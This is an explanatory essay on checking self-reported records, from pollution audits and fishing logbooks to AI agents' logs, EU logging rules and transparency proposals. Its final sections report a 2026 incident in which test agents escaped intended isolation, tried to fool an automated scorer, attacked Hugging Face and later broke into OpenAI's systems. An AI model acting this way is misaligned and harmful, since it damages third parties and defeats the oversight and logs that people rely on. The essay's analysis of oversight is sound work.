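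In practice, hardly anyone checked the auditors' work. Plants that reported a price had paid an average of ₹24,000 for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about ₹40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported. Plants also chose their own auditors, which gave an auditor good reason to become known for leniency. Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information.

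To find out how unreliable the audits were, the researchers paid independent engineering colleges to repeat the auditors' measurements at the same points in the plants. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, the auditors had reported 7% of plants above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59%. The auditors had placed 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% in the colleges' measurements. A reading just under the limit suits a dishonest auditor because it causes the plant no trouble and looks less suspicious than a very clean one. The auditors even overstated pollution at some clean plants, perhaps because inventing a standard figure cost less than measuring a low one. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit, so the audit reports needed verifying too.

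The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and lasted two years. About half of the plants, chosen at random, came under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat ₹45,000, enough to cover the work and a small profit, whatever the report contained.
- The colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning. Half of these back-checks took place within ten days of the auditor's visit.
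- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received ₹52,500 per audit, the next quarter ₹40,000 and the least accurate quarter ₹35,000.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under the old and new rules at the same time reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued. Auditors still put 39% of soot and dust readings just under the limit, where the colleges found only 14%.

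The plants under the new rules also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. But the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which started so far above the limits that they could improve a great deal and still exceed them.

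The regulator's penalties explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70% of cases. For readings below one and a half times the limit, it did so in under 10%. More truthful audits raised the chance of detection for every offender, but only the worst faced a penalty large enough to make cleaning up worthwhile.

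Because the researchers introduced the reforms as a package, they could not measure each part's effect. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay began to depend on accuracy, so the bonus probably had a separate effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. If plants can still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with back-checks. If the fee rises without back-checks, auditors can keep the extra money and still invent readings. Random assignment would fail if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring. They also warn that the colleges might collude with the auditors if the arrangement lasted longer than two years.

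The reform did nothing about missing reports. About 30% of plants sent the regulator no audit each year, under both the old and new rules. Some had closed or believed they were exempt, but Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the old rules, especially dirty plants were choosing not to report. Back-checks cannot reveal this because they start from a submitted report. The regulator would have to check a list of plants for those that had filed nothing.

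India has since adopted one of these reforms nationally, in the Environment Audit Rules that took effect on 29 August 2025. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* describes the rules as based on self-compliance backed by independent verification. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* reports that they provide for the random assignment of auditors, but questions whether the auditors will have enough capacity and independence. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, on the legal blog Law and Other Things, argues that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility. The Gujarat experiment gives a more specific reason for caution, which is that a plant that can't choose its auditor can still bribe the one it gets, and the auditor risks little by accepting if nobody repeats the measurements.

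### A skipper's logbook and the video

An engineer can return to a chimney ten days later and measure it again, but a fish thrown back into the sea is gone in seconds, and the skipper's logbook may be the only record of it. Fisheries managers need to know about discarded fish because many die and count towards the damage done to the stock.

In April 2006, the Canadian province of British Columbia began monitoring every commercial boat that uses hooks or traps to catch groundfish, which are species that live near the seabed. Stanley, Olsen and Fedoruk (2009) describe the system in *Independent Validation of the Accuracy of Yelloweye Rockfish Catch Estimates*. Cameras film the side of the boat where the crew hauls in the catch. Sensors on the winch, linked to satellite positioning, record when and where it runs. Crews must keep all rockfish, and monitors on the dock count and weigh every landing.

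The skipper still keeps the logbook, and reviewers audit 10% of the logbook material, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *The commercial groundfish integration program*. If the logbook passes, the department uses it as the official catch report. If it fails, the case goes to the department's groundfish managers, and the skipper may have to pay for a review of all the footage.

This audit tests whether the logbook is complete as well as accurate. Slides from the monitoring company Archipelago Marine Research (2011) list three comparisons, in which reviewers check the logbook against the dockside count, the video and the sensor data. Reviewers can start any of the three from an event and look for its entry in the logbook. A fish on the dock must have one, and if the winch ran for two hours one morning, the logbook should show a haul. Environmental Defense Fund's *Catch Shares & Monitoring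 Systems* (2011) adds that the dockside comparison contributes to a rating for each skipper, and that this rating determines how much of the skipper's video the reviewers watch.

On a trip of 50 hauls, a 10% sample is five hauls. A skipper who misreports one haul has a 10% chance that the reviewers will watch it, but if he misreports ten, they have about a two in three chance of watching at least one. The wider review that follows exposes the others and is also a financial penalty. Archipelago Marine Research, citing a 2011 paper by Stanley and others, puts the ordinary audit at about C$200 per day at sea, or 3% of the value of the catch. Reviewing all the video would cost about 150% more, so a failed audit on a ten-day trip could cost the skipper roughly C$3,000 extra. Nobody has to prove in court that he meant to deceive. In Andhra Pradesh, by contrast, officials confirmed irregularities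 at public hearings and then closed most of the cases.

The arithmetic works only if the skipper cannot predict which hauls will be sampled and those hauls resemble the rest of his fishing. In a thesis on the programme, Gravelle (2016) lists non-random sampling among the programme's weaknesses, but found evidence that the sampled hauls were representative and that the system in most cases gave good information on the species studied.

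*Changes in logbook reporting by commercial fishers* (Emery, Noriega and colleagues, 2019) compared logbooks from Australian fisheries in the two years after they introduced cameras on 1 July 2015 with those from the previous six years. EM4Fish's *Australia's Perspectives on the Benefits of Electronic Monitoring* reports significant changes in what skippers recorded about discarded fish and encounters with protected species, and more accurate logbooks in general. People on shore had been least able to check the entries on discards and protected species, because animals thrown back at sea never reach the dock.

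The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Electronic Monitoring on Fishing Vessels Improves Self-Reporting* (2019) attributes the change to the cameras. This is probably right, but the study compares two periods, and the fish or the fishing methods may also have changed between them. The cameras also did not make every logbook reliable. Emery, Noriega and Parsa (2023), in *An evaluation of the reliability of electronic monitoring and logbook data*, compared logbooks with video in one of Australia's fisheries. The two agreed well on most of the fish that crews kept but less well on discards, and agreement varied significantly from boat to boat. Those differences give managers a reason to watch more video from some boats than from others, as happens under British Columbia's rating. But if crews on boats with good ratings learn that nobody watches any of their video, they have less reason to keep their logbooks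 accurate.

### The cost of inspection and the items it leaves out

Olken's audits cost $335 per village and reduced theft by about $468. The cost was nearly 4% of the average project, a much larger share than Andhra Pradesh spent on its social audits. Olken suggests that auditing a quarter or half of the projects might achieve most of the benefit of auditing them all. The deterrence condition partly supports this. Once p is high enough to make cheating unprofitable for an official, more inspections don't deter him further, though they may still deter someone with more to gain.

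Sampling also saves money at sea. By Archipelago Marine Research's figures, human observers would cost about C$800 a day, compared with C$200 for the video audit. The Gujarat reform cost an estimated $1,300 per plant and produced about $7,300 in benefits from lower pollution. Duflo and colleagues call these numbers far from definitive, because they depend on how much harm each unit of pollution does and leave out some of what plants spent on reducing it.

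An inspection can also push misconduct towards things that the inspector doesn't examine. The auditors in Java checked the accounts and the road, but not who had got the jobs. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on it than in other villages, a large difference given that only about 30% of all households surveyed had such work. Olken found no similar increase for people with many social connections, whom an official might also trust to build a good road, and relatives of village officials were more likely to get the better-paid jobs. He therefore thinks it more likely that nepotism replaced theft than that officials hired relatives because they trusted their work, though he doesn't consider the evidence definitive. Officials in Andhra Pradesh may similarly have shifted their misconduct from wages to materials.

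An inspector can limit this by giving every kind of entry some chance of a check. Suppose an office makes 100 entries for wages and 100 for materials, and the inspector has time for 42 checks. If the gain from a false entry is still ₹1,000 and the penalty ₹5,000, the chance of detection must be above 20% to make a false entry unprofitable. If she checks only wages, the chance there is 42%, but false entries for materials carry no risk. If she divides her checks equally, the chance is 21% for both, which is enough. But materials are harder to judge. If she recognises only half of the false materials entries she checks, she needs 41 checks on materials to get above 20%, or 62 in total with the 21 for wages.

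## Records made by instruments or by the other party

Entries for materials are hard to judge because the cement has usually gone into the road before the inspector arrives. A government can avoid some of this checking by getting its figures from a source other than the official under scrutiny. Suppose a storekeeper in Lakshmi's village writes "100 bags of cement received" in a ledger. If the programme gives him a tablet and he types "100 bags" into it, this digitised self-entry reaches the district sooner, but he still supplies the figure. With automatic capture, a scale would weigh the lorry and send the result straight to the district, so the figure would not depend on what the storekeeper typed. The district could also ask the supplier how many bags he sold. The supplier's books are a counterpart record, which the other party to a transaction keeps for its own purposes.

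### Air monitors in Chinese cities

China's central government judges city officials partly by whether they meet its targets, and clean air became an important one. The officials' own environmental bureaus collected pollution readings from monitoring stations and submitted them to the central government, which did not validate them. A bureau could leave out the most polluted hours or report a lower number.

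In 2008 the US Embassy in Beijing began posting its own hourly pollution readings on Twitter. They were typically higher than the official statistics, which people began to doubt. The Chinese government later built a network in which stations send their readings to the central government in real time and the public can see them every hour. If nearby stations report conflicting readings, the system raises an alert.

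Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used the change to estimate how far cities had understated their pollution. They concentrated on PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across, because the stations kept measuring it with the same equipment and method. The government required 74 cities to join the network by 1 January 2013, another 116 by 1 January 2014 and the remaining 177 by November 2014. The last group's stations were new and had no earlier readings, so the study covered 654 stations in 123 cities from the first two groups.

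The study compared the readings each station reported just before and just after the switch to automation. Reported PM10 jumped by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average after automation. On average, the cities had been reporting about 65 when the true figure was 100.

Satellite and consulate data suggest that the air itself did not get dirtier at the switch, even though both deadlines fell in winter, when pollution in China is at its worst. Greenstone and colleagues used data from two NASA satellites that measure how much sunlight the particles in the air block. The satellite readings did not jump at the switch, and after adjusting for season and weather, they estimated a change of zero. Readings from US consulates in five Chinese cities showed no significant jump either.

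Cities could join before their deadline, so some officials might have picked a date when cleaner air would hide the change. But in the 84 cities that switched on the deadline, the jump was larger, at 57 micrograms. Over the following year, cities that had switched still reported roughly 24% to 32% more PM10 than comparison cities that had not.

The pattern across pollutants suggests that officials altered the figures that mattered to their careers. PM10 determined a city's official pollution index more than 90% of the time. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose only 6% at the switch, and sulphur dioxide showed no statistically clear change.

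Only 33 of the 74 cities with nearly continuous readings showed a statistically clear jump, and understatement was more common in poorer and more polluted cities. The other 49 cities had reported no PM10 for more than two months before they switched. They were installing and testing equipment for other pollutants, which may fully explain the gap, but the missing readings make it hard to tell how accurately each city had been reporting.

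The monitors had been measuring PM10 all along. Automation removed the step at which a city employee could drop or change a reading before it reached the central government.

### School tests on paper and on tablets

Indian schools had a similar problem, though no machine was involved. Since 2011 the state of Madhya Pradesh has tested more than six million pupils a year and recorded each child's results. ThePrint reported that NITI Aayog, the central government's policy institute, called the programme a "best practice".

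Singh and Berg (2024), in *Myths of Official Measurement*, checked the official results by independently retesting a sample of the pupils on a sample of the same questions a few weeks later. The official data showed twice the achievement found in the retest, so a class that could answer 30% of the questions would have appeared in the records as answering about 60%.

Within the same schools, the gap was smaller in grades that used several versions of the test booklet and sent papers to outside markers. Different booklets make it harder for pupils to copy or for a teacher to read out one set of answers, and outside marking takes the scoring away from the teacher. Children may forget things in a few weeks, or try less hard in a test that their school did not set, but neither explains why the gap was smaller in those grades.

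The cheating is odd because the scores seem to have had few consequences. *Myths of Official Measurement*, the abstract of a talk on this research, reports little evidence that the scores led to any change through accountability. But under the deterrence condition in the previous section, a teacher whose chance of being caught is close to zero needs only a small reason to cheat, such as avoiding an awkward conversation with a parent.

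*Improving administrative data at scale*, from the Stockholm School of Economics, describes an experiment in 2,400 schools in Andhra Pradesh that compared paper tests with tests on tablets. In *Myths of Official Measurement*, Singh (2020) found that paper tests supervised by teachers severely exaggerated achievement in both government and private schools. He found no evidence of this distortion in the tablet tests.

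A tablet can store a child's answer as she gives it, so nobody has to mark the paper or copy the score. An adult beside her could still whisper the answer, so the result is evidence for the whole testing procedure rather than for the tablet itself. If the state had kept the paper tests and had teachers type the marks into tablets, the scores would have arrived sooner, but they would have been just as inaccurate.

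### Naming the workers before the money arrives

Bihar, a poor state in eastern India, tried to make false entries in the employment programme's records easier to catch by changing when officials had to enter information. Under the old system, a village council received an advance to spend on wages and materials. When the money ran out, the council asked the block for more and certified that it had spent the last instalment, without naming anyone it had paid. The block ratified the request, the district authorised it, and the money took an average of three months to arrive.

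Officials entered the workers' names in the public database afterwards. In a typical council it took about six months for 60% of the spending to appear there. By then a worker whom an auditor wanted to question might have moved away or forgotten the details.

From September 2012, some councils no longer received an advance for wages. Instead, an official had to enter each worker's details and pay in a government financial system, which automatically transferred that amount from the state's account to the council's. If a village owed 20 people ₹1,800 each for a week's work on a pond, its officials could previously spend the ₹36,000 and decide months later which names to record. Now they had to supply 20 names to get the money, and an auditor could look for those people while villagers still remembered the work.

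Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2020), in *E-governance, Accountability, and Leakage in Public Programs*, tested the change in an experiment covering 33 million people. They chose 69 blocks at random for the new system and left 126 on the old one. Santhosh Mathew, a co-author, ran Bihar's rural development department at the time and helped design the reform. The random choice of blocks and several independent sources of data limit how far his role could have affected the results.

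Over seven months, councils under the new system spent 24% less than other councils. This could have meant less theft or less work for villagers. The researchers surveyed 9,670 households and found no sign that people had worked less. If anything, slightly more households had worked, but the estimates are imprecise because only about 3% had worked in those months. Surveyors also visited a sample of listed projects and found 85% of them, with no difference between the two groups of councils.

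Banerjee and colleagues looked for invented households by comparing the programme's job cards with a census. Software searched for the names of more than six million workers among the 34 million people the census counted in the same districts. A household with a job card but no census entry was more likely to be invented. Among single-worker cards that officials used during the experiment, the software matched 68% under the old system and about two percentage points more under the new one. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that the number of unmatched beneficiaries fell by 5%.

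That figure is a poor measure of how many ghosts disappeared, because a real worker goes unmatched if two officials spelled her name differently. If 32 cards in every 100 had no match and half of those were spelling problems, a fall of two would remove two of 16 ghosts, or one in eight. The comparison also misses cases where officials used a real household's name without giving it work, so it can't account for all of the fall in spending.

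The number of days recorded for each working household did not fall, which fits the way the reform worked. An auditor can quickly establish that a person doesn't exist, but must still rely on a worker's memory to establish that she worked four days instead of six. Auditors did become more effective. In the months just after the experiment, 10% of audits found irregularities in the areas that had used the new system, compared with 5% elsewhere. The officials' own declarations of wealth also suggest that the reform had an effect, since the median value of their cash, jewellery and other movable assets was about 10% lower in the reform areas. Those declarations were also unverified, although lying in one was an offence.

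The extra control delayed workers' wages. In the autumn of 2012, workers under the old system waited about 70 days to be paid, and those under the new one reported waiting 46 days more. Officials had to travel to the block office to enter the data and often put off the trip, while the bank let small payment requests pile up before processing them.

Programme officials lobbied against the reform, and Bihar abandoned it in April 2013. The household survey was not yet ready, and the only available figures were the government's own, which showed lower spending and slower payment. Officials could present these figures as proof that the reform was destroying the programme.

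The central government extended a similar system to most of the country between 2012 and 2015, this time paying wages directly into workers' accounts. Spending on labour fell by 19% and stayed lower for several years. Banerjee and colleagues think this reflects less theft, as in Bihar, but they had no national household survey to confirm it. Drèze and Somanchi's comparison of later surveys with the official totals suggests that corruption has since returned, so the lasting fall in spending is weak evidence that the entries became accurate.

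### What companies pay and what governments receive

When a mining company pays tax, both the company and the government record the payment. An official who pockets part of it needs to understate what the government received, but the company has every reason to claim credit for the full amount. Reconciliation means comparing the two records in both directions to find what each has that the other lacks. If the company lists a payment of $100 million and the treasury lists $80 million, someone has to explain the $20 million difference.

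Nearly 60 countries do some version of this through the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), which sets an international standard for disclosure in oil, gas and mining. In each country, a group of representatives from government, companies and civil society oversees the work.

Tanzania's report for the financial year 2021/22 compared 44 companies' figures with the government's. According to Daily News' *Government earns 1.8tri/- from extractive sector*, the companies reported paying 1.878 trillion shillings and the government reported receiving 1.877 trillion. Before rounding, the gap was 402 million shillings, or 0.021% of the revenue. Under Tanzanian law, a discrepancy of 1% goes to the Controller and Auditor General, according to The Citizen's *Report uncovers Sh402 million hole in mining revenue*. One per cent would have been almost 19 billion shillings. The minister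 for minerals still asked a parliamentary committee to investigate, because the money was public.

As with India's totals of days worked, errors in opposite directions can cancel out, so the auditor would need to apply the 1% test to each company and each tax.

Most discrepancies may also have innocent causes. *Tanzania may launch independent audit into mines*, a press article reposted on the forum JamiiForums, describes the country's first EITI report, in which companies listed payments of $135.5 million and the government listed receipts of $99.5 million. After the national auditor investigated, the gap of $36 million shrank to $1.5 million. *Wamekishakwiba tena?*, another article reposted there, quotes an audit director who worked on the comparison and complained that companies had reported on an accruals basis when they should have used a cash basis. Under accruals, a company counts tax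 owed for June in June, even if it pays in July. If the financial year ends on 30 June, the company and the treasury will record the same payment in different years, even though both followed their own rules.

The current standard dates from 2023 and, under the timetable in EITI (2023), has applied to country assessments since 1 January 2025. EITI requires countries to break the figures down by project, company, government body and type of revenue, which makes it harder for errors to cancel out unnoticed. Figures for 2023 had to be public by the end of 2025. The national group must assess whether independent auditors examine the government's revenues credibly, and adopt a data quality procedure that the EITI board has endorsed.

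The standard is looser on other points. An independent audit of the disclosures is "expected", which in EITI's terms means the group must consider the matter and document its discussion. The group may also agree, under the same rules on data quality, that only companies or only the government will disclose a payment. Such a figure may be correct, but there is no second figure to check it against.

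Matching figures show that the treasury received what the company paid, but not that the company paid what it owed. If a company pumps 100 barrels of oil, declares 90 and pays royalties on 90, its accounts will still match the treasury's. Kaieteur News (2023) reported that Guyana, which had earned more than $3 billion from oil since 2019, still had no independent system for monitoring daily production. The 2023 standard requires a country to disclose how it verifies production figures and any weaknesses it finds. A country can meet that requirement by admitting that its checks are poor, which at least warns readers not to rely on the production figures.

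### How false figures survive

An instrument can work properly and still give a misleading figure. Chinese newspapers have reported people spraying water in front of air monitors, though Greenstone and colleagues think this may be less common than dropping or altering readings. A city could also put its monitor in a park, where the reading would be accurate for the park but too low for the surrounding streets. Comparing neighbouring stations can reveal that one monitor has been sprayed, but it is less useful if the city has chosen sites with unusually clean air for all of them.

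Officials who can't change a reading may prefer to have none. Under China's old rules, 60 days of readings were enough for an annual average, so a city could lose the 305 dirtiest days and still report one. The new system requires 324 days, so a city can lose only 41. It also requires 20 hours of readings for a daily figure, up from 12. Rules like these discourage officials from losing readings on purpose, provided that a city faces some penalty for having no average to report.

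Checking one party's records against the other's doesn't expose fraud when both parties share the proceeds. Suppose a mining company owes $100 million in tax. It pays $80 million, gives an official $5 million for accepting that figure and keeps $15 million. Both sides record $80 million, so comparing their records reveals no discrepancy. This can also happen in India's direct payment system, where village and bank officials can together open an account for an invented worker and withdraw the wages. The bank's record will then match the false entry on the muster roll, because the bank did make the payment.

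A third record can sometimes expose such an agreement if it comes from someone who took no part in it. EITI suggests countries could compare the value of their exports with the imports the destination country reports. A company that understates the value of a copper shipment to its own government would then need the buyer's customs declaration to match. Freight and insurance costs can make honest figures differ too, so a small gap would prove little.

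Finally, people may find a discrepancy and do nothing about it. Mozambique's EITI report for 2018 found a gap of 190.8 million meticais, about 1.04% of the revenue, which under Tanzania's rule would have been just large enough to go to the national auditor. Club of Mozambique, a news site, reported that neither the companies nor the tax authority had explained the gap by the time the report was submitted. It also reported that the state's auditor then found differences between two sets of the government's own figures for 2019, "as in previous years". Officials have little reason to correct a discrepancy that passes without consequence each year.

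### Who controls the input

These cases suggest judging a proposal for automation by what the audited party would have to do to change one figure. Automation worked in Chinese cities because it took control of the readings away from them. Before 2013, a city employee could delete a line before sending in the day's readings. Afterwards, he had to tamper with the air around the monitor repeatedly, without making its readings inconsistent with those of nearby monitors.

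New equipment does little by itself if the audited party still controls what gets recorded. In India's employment programme, supervisors using the attendance app still chose what to photograph, and the electronic muster rolls listed whichever names local officials had registered.

Bihar falls between these cases. Its officials still entered the names themselves in the new digital system, and the recorded days per household did not fall. But the officials now had to enter the names before they got the money, and auditors could find the people named before memories faded. The software helped because it gave someone outside the village council an earlier chance to check the entries.

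A harness can also log an AI agent's actions automatically, but the company under scrutiny still controls what goes into the log if it can reconfigure the harness.

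## What AI agents' logs contain, and the proposals to publish them

How much that control matters depends on what the log contains and who else has a record of the same events. In an invented example, Priya, an employee of a small firm, tells its AI agent to pay a printer's invoice. The harness records the payment in one entry.

| Field | Example | Where the content comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 October 2026, 14:03:22 | The clock of the computer that runs the harness |
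| Instruction | "Pay Hollis Printing's September invoice" | Priya |
| Stated reason | "The invoice matches the purchase order, so I will pay it" | The model |
| Tool call | make_payment | The model |
| Arguments | £1,240 to the account ending 4471 | The model |
| Approval | "Approved by Priya, 14:03:51" | The harness's approval window |
| Result | "Accepted, reference 88213" | The bank's software |

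The harness wrote every line, including those that record Priya's instruction and the bank's reply, so a reader sees both only as the harness copied them. Chan describes logs that also cover the model's criticism of its own plans and changes to its memory, and logs that cover only actions above some level of significance. But if the firm logs only payments above £1,000, an agent that pays the £1,240 in two halves leaves no entry.

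The agent's stated reason for an action is the weakest evidence in a log entry, because a language model can write that an invoice matches a purchase order without having opened the order. The claim has some support only if an earlier entry shows a tool call that opened the order.

The result is better evidence, because the bank's software produced it. But "accepted" means only that the bank took the instruction. The bank might reverse the payment an hour later, or a fraudster might have changed the account number on the invoice, in which case every field could be accurate and Hollis Printing would still not have been paid. To learn whether the printer got the money, someone would have to check the printer's bank statement.

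Chan therefore distinguishes two logs of the same action. The deployer, the company that runs the agent and offers it to users, can normally see all the agent's inputs and outputs. A tool provider sees only the requests that reach its service. Here the bank would know about the £1,240 but not Priya's instruction or the purchase order. An auditor with both logs could check each against the other, as mining countries compare tax payments with receipts. This becomes harder when one agent starts others to do parts of a job, because the auditor must first find and join all their logs.

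### Who would read the log

Chan's 2024 paper set out options for keeping such logs but did not recommend adopting them immediately. Deployers and tool providers would keep the logs, and investigators could use them after an accident. How much each reader saw would depend on what they needed. A regulator might see only that a firm's agents made 4,000 payments last month, or it might see each payment without names. If it showed a compelling need, it might see the entry with Priya's name in it. Chan mentions giving the public summary statistics about where agents operate.

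The European Union's AI Act makes some of these logs compulsory. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* explains that the Act never mentions AI agents by name, so the rules for an agent depend on its use. An agent that filters job applicants or scores requests for credit generally counts as high-risk. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to keep logs automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, monitor it once it is on the market, and monitor its operation. The Act doesn't specify which fields the logs must contain, and two technical standards that might do so were still drafts in April 2026.

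Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer. A national authority that gives reasons can demand access to the provider's logs under Article 21. None of these articles requires anyone to publish a log.

The duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. The amendment came into force on 27 July, The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

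Six months may be too short a time to keep logs. Chan gives the example of an agent that screens and hires staff. Its bias might show up only after years of decisions. An applicant rejected in January may not suspect discrimination until September, when the company could already have lawfully deleted the log.

Help Net Security also argues that a log has no value as evidence if its keeper could have altered it without anyone noticing. The article's author is building a tool that signs agents' logs. The claim goes too far, because an unverified log can still be evidence against its keeper. If a deployer's own log showed that the agent had rejected every applicant over 50, a court would have good reason to believe it.

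### Opening the records to everyone

Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project for an agreement between the United States and China on AI development, sets out a much more open arrangement. The blog Planned Obsolescence, written by a staff member of the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes the plan's central idea, "total research transparency". Roughly, everyone could see whatever any AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and run any experiment a researcher can run. The exceptions include customers' data and the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

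The plan concerns research, so it would not make the record of Priya's payment public. Taken literally, though, it would make public the logs of agents that a company tests internally, because the company's researchers can read those logs.

The blog's argument for total transparency is based on how METR gathered information from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta for its *Frontier Risk Report*. METR's questions had to be clearly related to the risk of AI systems acting against their developers' wishes, and lawyers and communications staff vetted each company's answers. A friend of the author compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of looking at the blueprints. The companies could also redact what they had shared, so for months only a small group within METR could discuss all of it. Under total transparency, outsiders would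 not have to know in advance which facts would matter.

It would also destroy much of the value of the companies' trade secrets and much of America's lead over China. The author thinks it would be very hard to achieve and expects a more limited system that relies on outside auditors.

Smaller steps are easier than publishing full logs. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) links to a public list of incidents and rates how far each agent exceeded its instructions and what it did to hide this. Such a list shows what agents have done but not how often, since it contains only cases that somebody noticed and reported. A company could also publish short fingerprints of its logs and keep the logs private.

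### What full publication would expose

Agents' logs reveal a great deal about their users. Chan warns that if agents take over many of a person's activities, information about the agent may amount to information about the person. An agent with access to a user's files could copy a medical letter into its log, and data protection law would then apply to the log. Governments could also use such logs for surveillance. Some deployers promise business customers that they will keep no logs, or will delete them after a set time. If these deployers had to publish those customers' logs, they would first have to start keeping them.

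Removing names doesn't always hide who an entry is about. If the entry for £1,240 to a printer in a small town omitted Priya's name, the printer could still recognise it. Removing the amount and the payee as well would protect her better, but then nobody could match the entry to a bank statement.

Logs can also contain passwords and working instructions for breaking into computers. A company has a good reason to withhold these, at least until the people at risk have changed the passwords and fixed the security flaws. Outsiders have more difficulty judging its case for withholding trade secrets, because the company decides what counts as a trade secret and may apply the label to entries that are only embarrassing.

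*Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, proposes a compromise in which each developer publishes a risk report. The report would contain the evidence about catastrophic risks from the developer's models, including incidents, interviews with staff and questions that the evidence cannot settle. The company could remove very dangerous information, and trade secrets that have little bearing on risk, under a published redaction policy. Outside experts with no financial ties to the company would read the full version and state publicly whether the company had followed its policy and whether the redactions removed important evidence.

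Redwood prefers this to a safety case, a document arguing that a model is safe, because people who have to write one may stop looking for evidence that the model is unsafe. In its post, Redwood agrees that developers should carry the burden of proof, but expects that requiring safety cases would mostly produce bad ones.

A risk report is much shorter than the logs behind it, so more people could read it. But the reviewers Redwood describes would mainly assess whether the information is sufficient if it is true. They could discover that the company had cut an incident from the public version, but not necessarily that an agent's log had omitted it. Redwood would ideally have outsiders write the report too, with the same access as employees, but acknowledges that staff may share less with one another if they expect an outsider to publish it.

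### The EU's database of moderation decisions

The EU already runs a public database that resembles a published agent log. Under its Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform that removes a post or restricts an account must give the user its reasons. Platforms above a certain size must also send a record of each decision, without personal data, to the DSA Transparency Database, which the European Commission opened in September 2023. Platforms write these records themselves, reporting the restriction, the law or rule behind it, the type of content, the dates, whether software found the content and whether software made the decision.

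Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA's Transparency Database*, analysed all 353 million records that the EU's eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days, and compared them with the same companies' transparency reports. A notable fraction of the data was inconsistent, with the most inconsistencies in X's data. The platforms had only partly followed the database's structure, partly because it did not fully suit what they had to report.

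The audit could find contradictions because each platform had described its moderation twice. Agreement between the two accounts would have proved little, since the same company wrote both. In *Automated Transparency*, Kaushal and colleagues (2024) examined 131 million records from November 2023. They found some gains in transparency but also problems with compliance, and concluded that the database left platforms wide discretion over what they disclosed.

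The records do not include the posts, so if a platform reports that its software removed a video for violence, a researcher cannot tell whether the video was violent. The person who posted it can, and the platform must send that person its reasons. An agent's log would often have no reader who could check an entry this way. Priya could check a published entry about her payment, but if the agent had opened a colleague's salary file on the way, the colleague would not be notified and so would not know to look.

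### The records of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 several organisations had to use records to reconstruct what hundreds of agents had done. OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that it did not plan to release. It meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a shared software store, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood conclude in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents were mainly trying to learn how to fool the test's automated scorer.

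Hugging Face discovered the attack from its own records and announced it on 16 July, before anyone at OpenAI had connected it with the test. The company reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face produced this reconstruction by matching its platform's logs with logs that the attackers had left on a rented computer elsewhere.

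In Chan's terms, Hugging Face had the tool provider's view. It could see what the agents did to its systems but not why. OpenAI had the deployer's view, with transcripts of the agents' reasoning and tool calls and a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files from the period.

The companies identified the attackers by comparing their records. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files its agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack. During its own investigation, it had also found the address of OpenAI's software store and the same storage account. Neither company had written the other's records, so the match was strong evidence.

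OpenAI had received earlier warnings. According to its technical report on the incident, a team noticed around 26 May that agents were using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Investigators linked the activity to the same hacking test, but the staff on call said there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of the software store. The responders shut it down and kept its storage, and testing resumed two days later. The leaders responsible for incidents did not yet understand the significance of the message board.

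### What the outside investigators could confirm

AI executives soon demanded more information, including how the AI had rationalised its behaviour, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI promised a technical report and invited Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt to its offices. METR had estimated that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The three investigators had six days over three visits. OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the research model.

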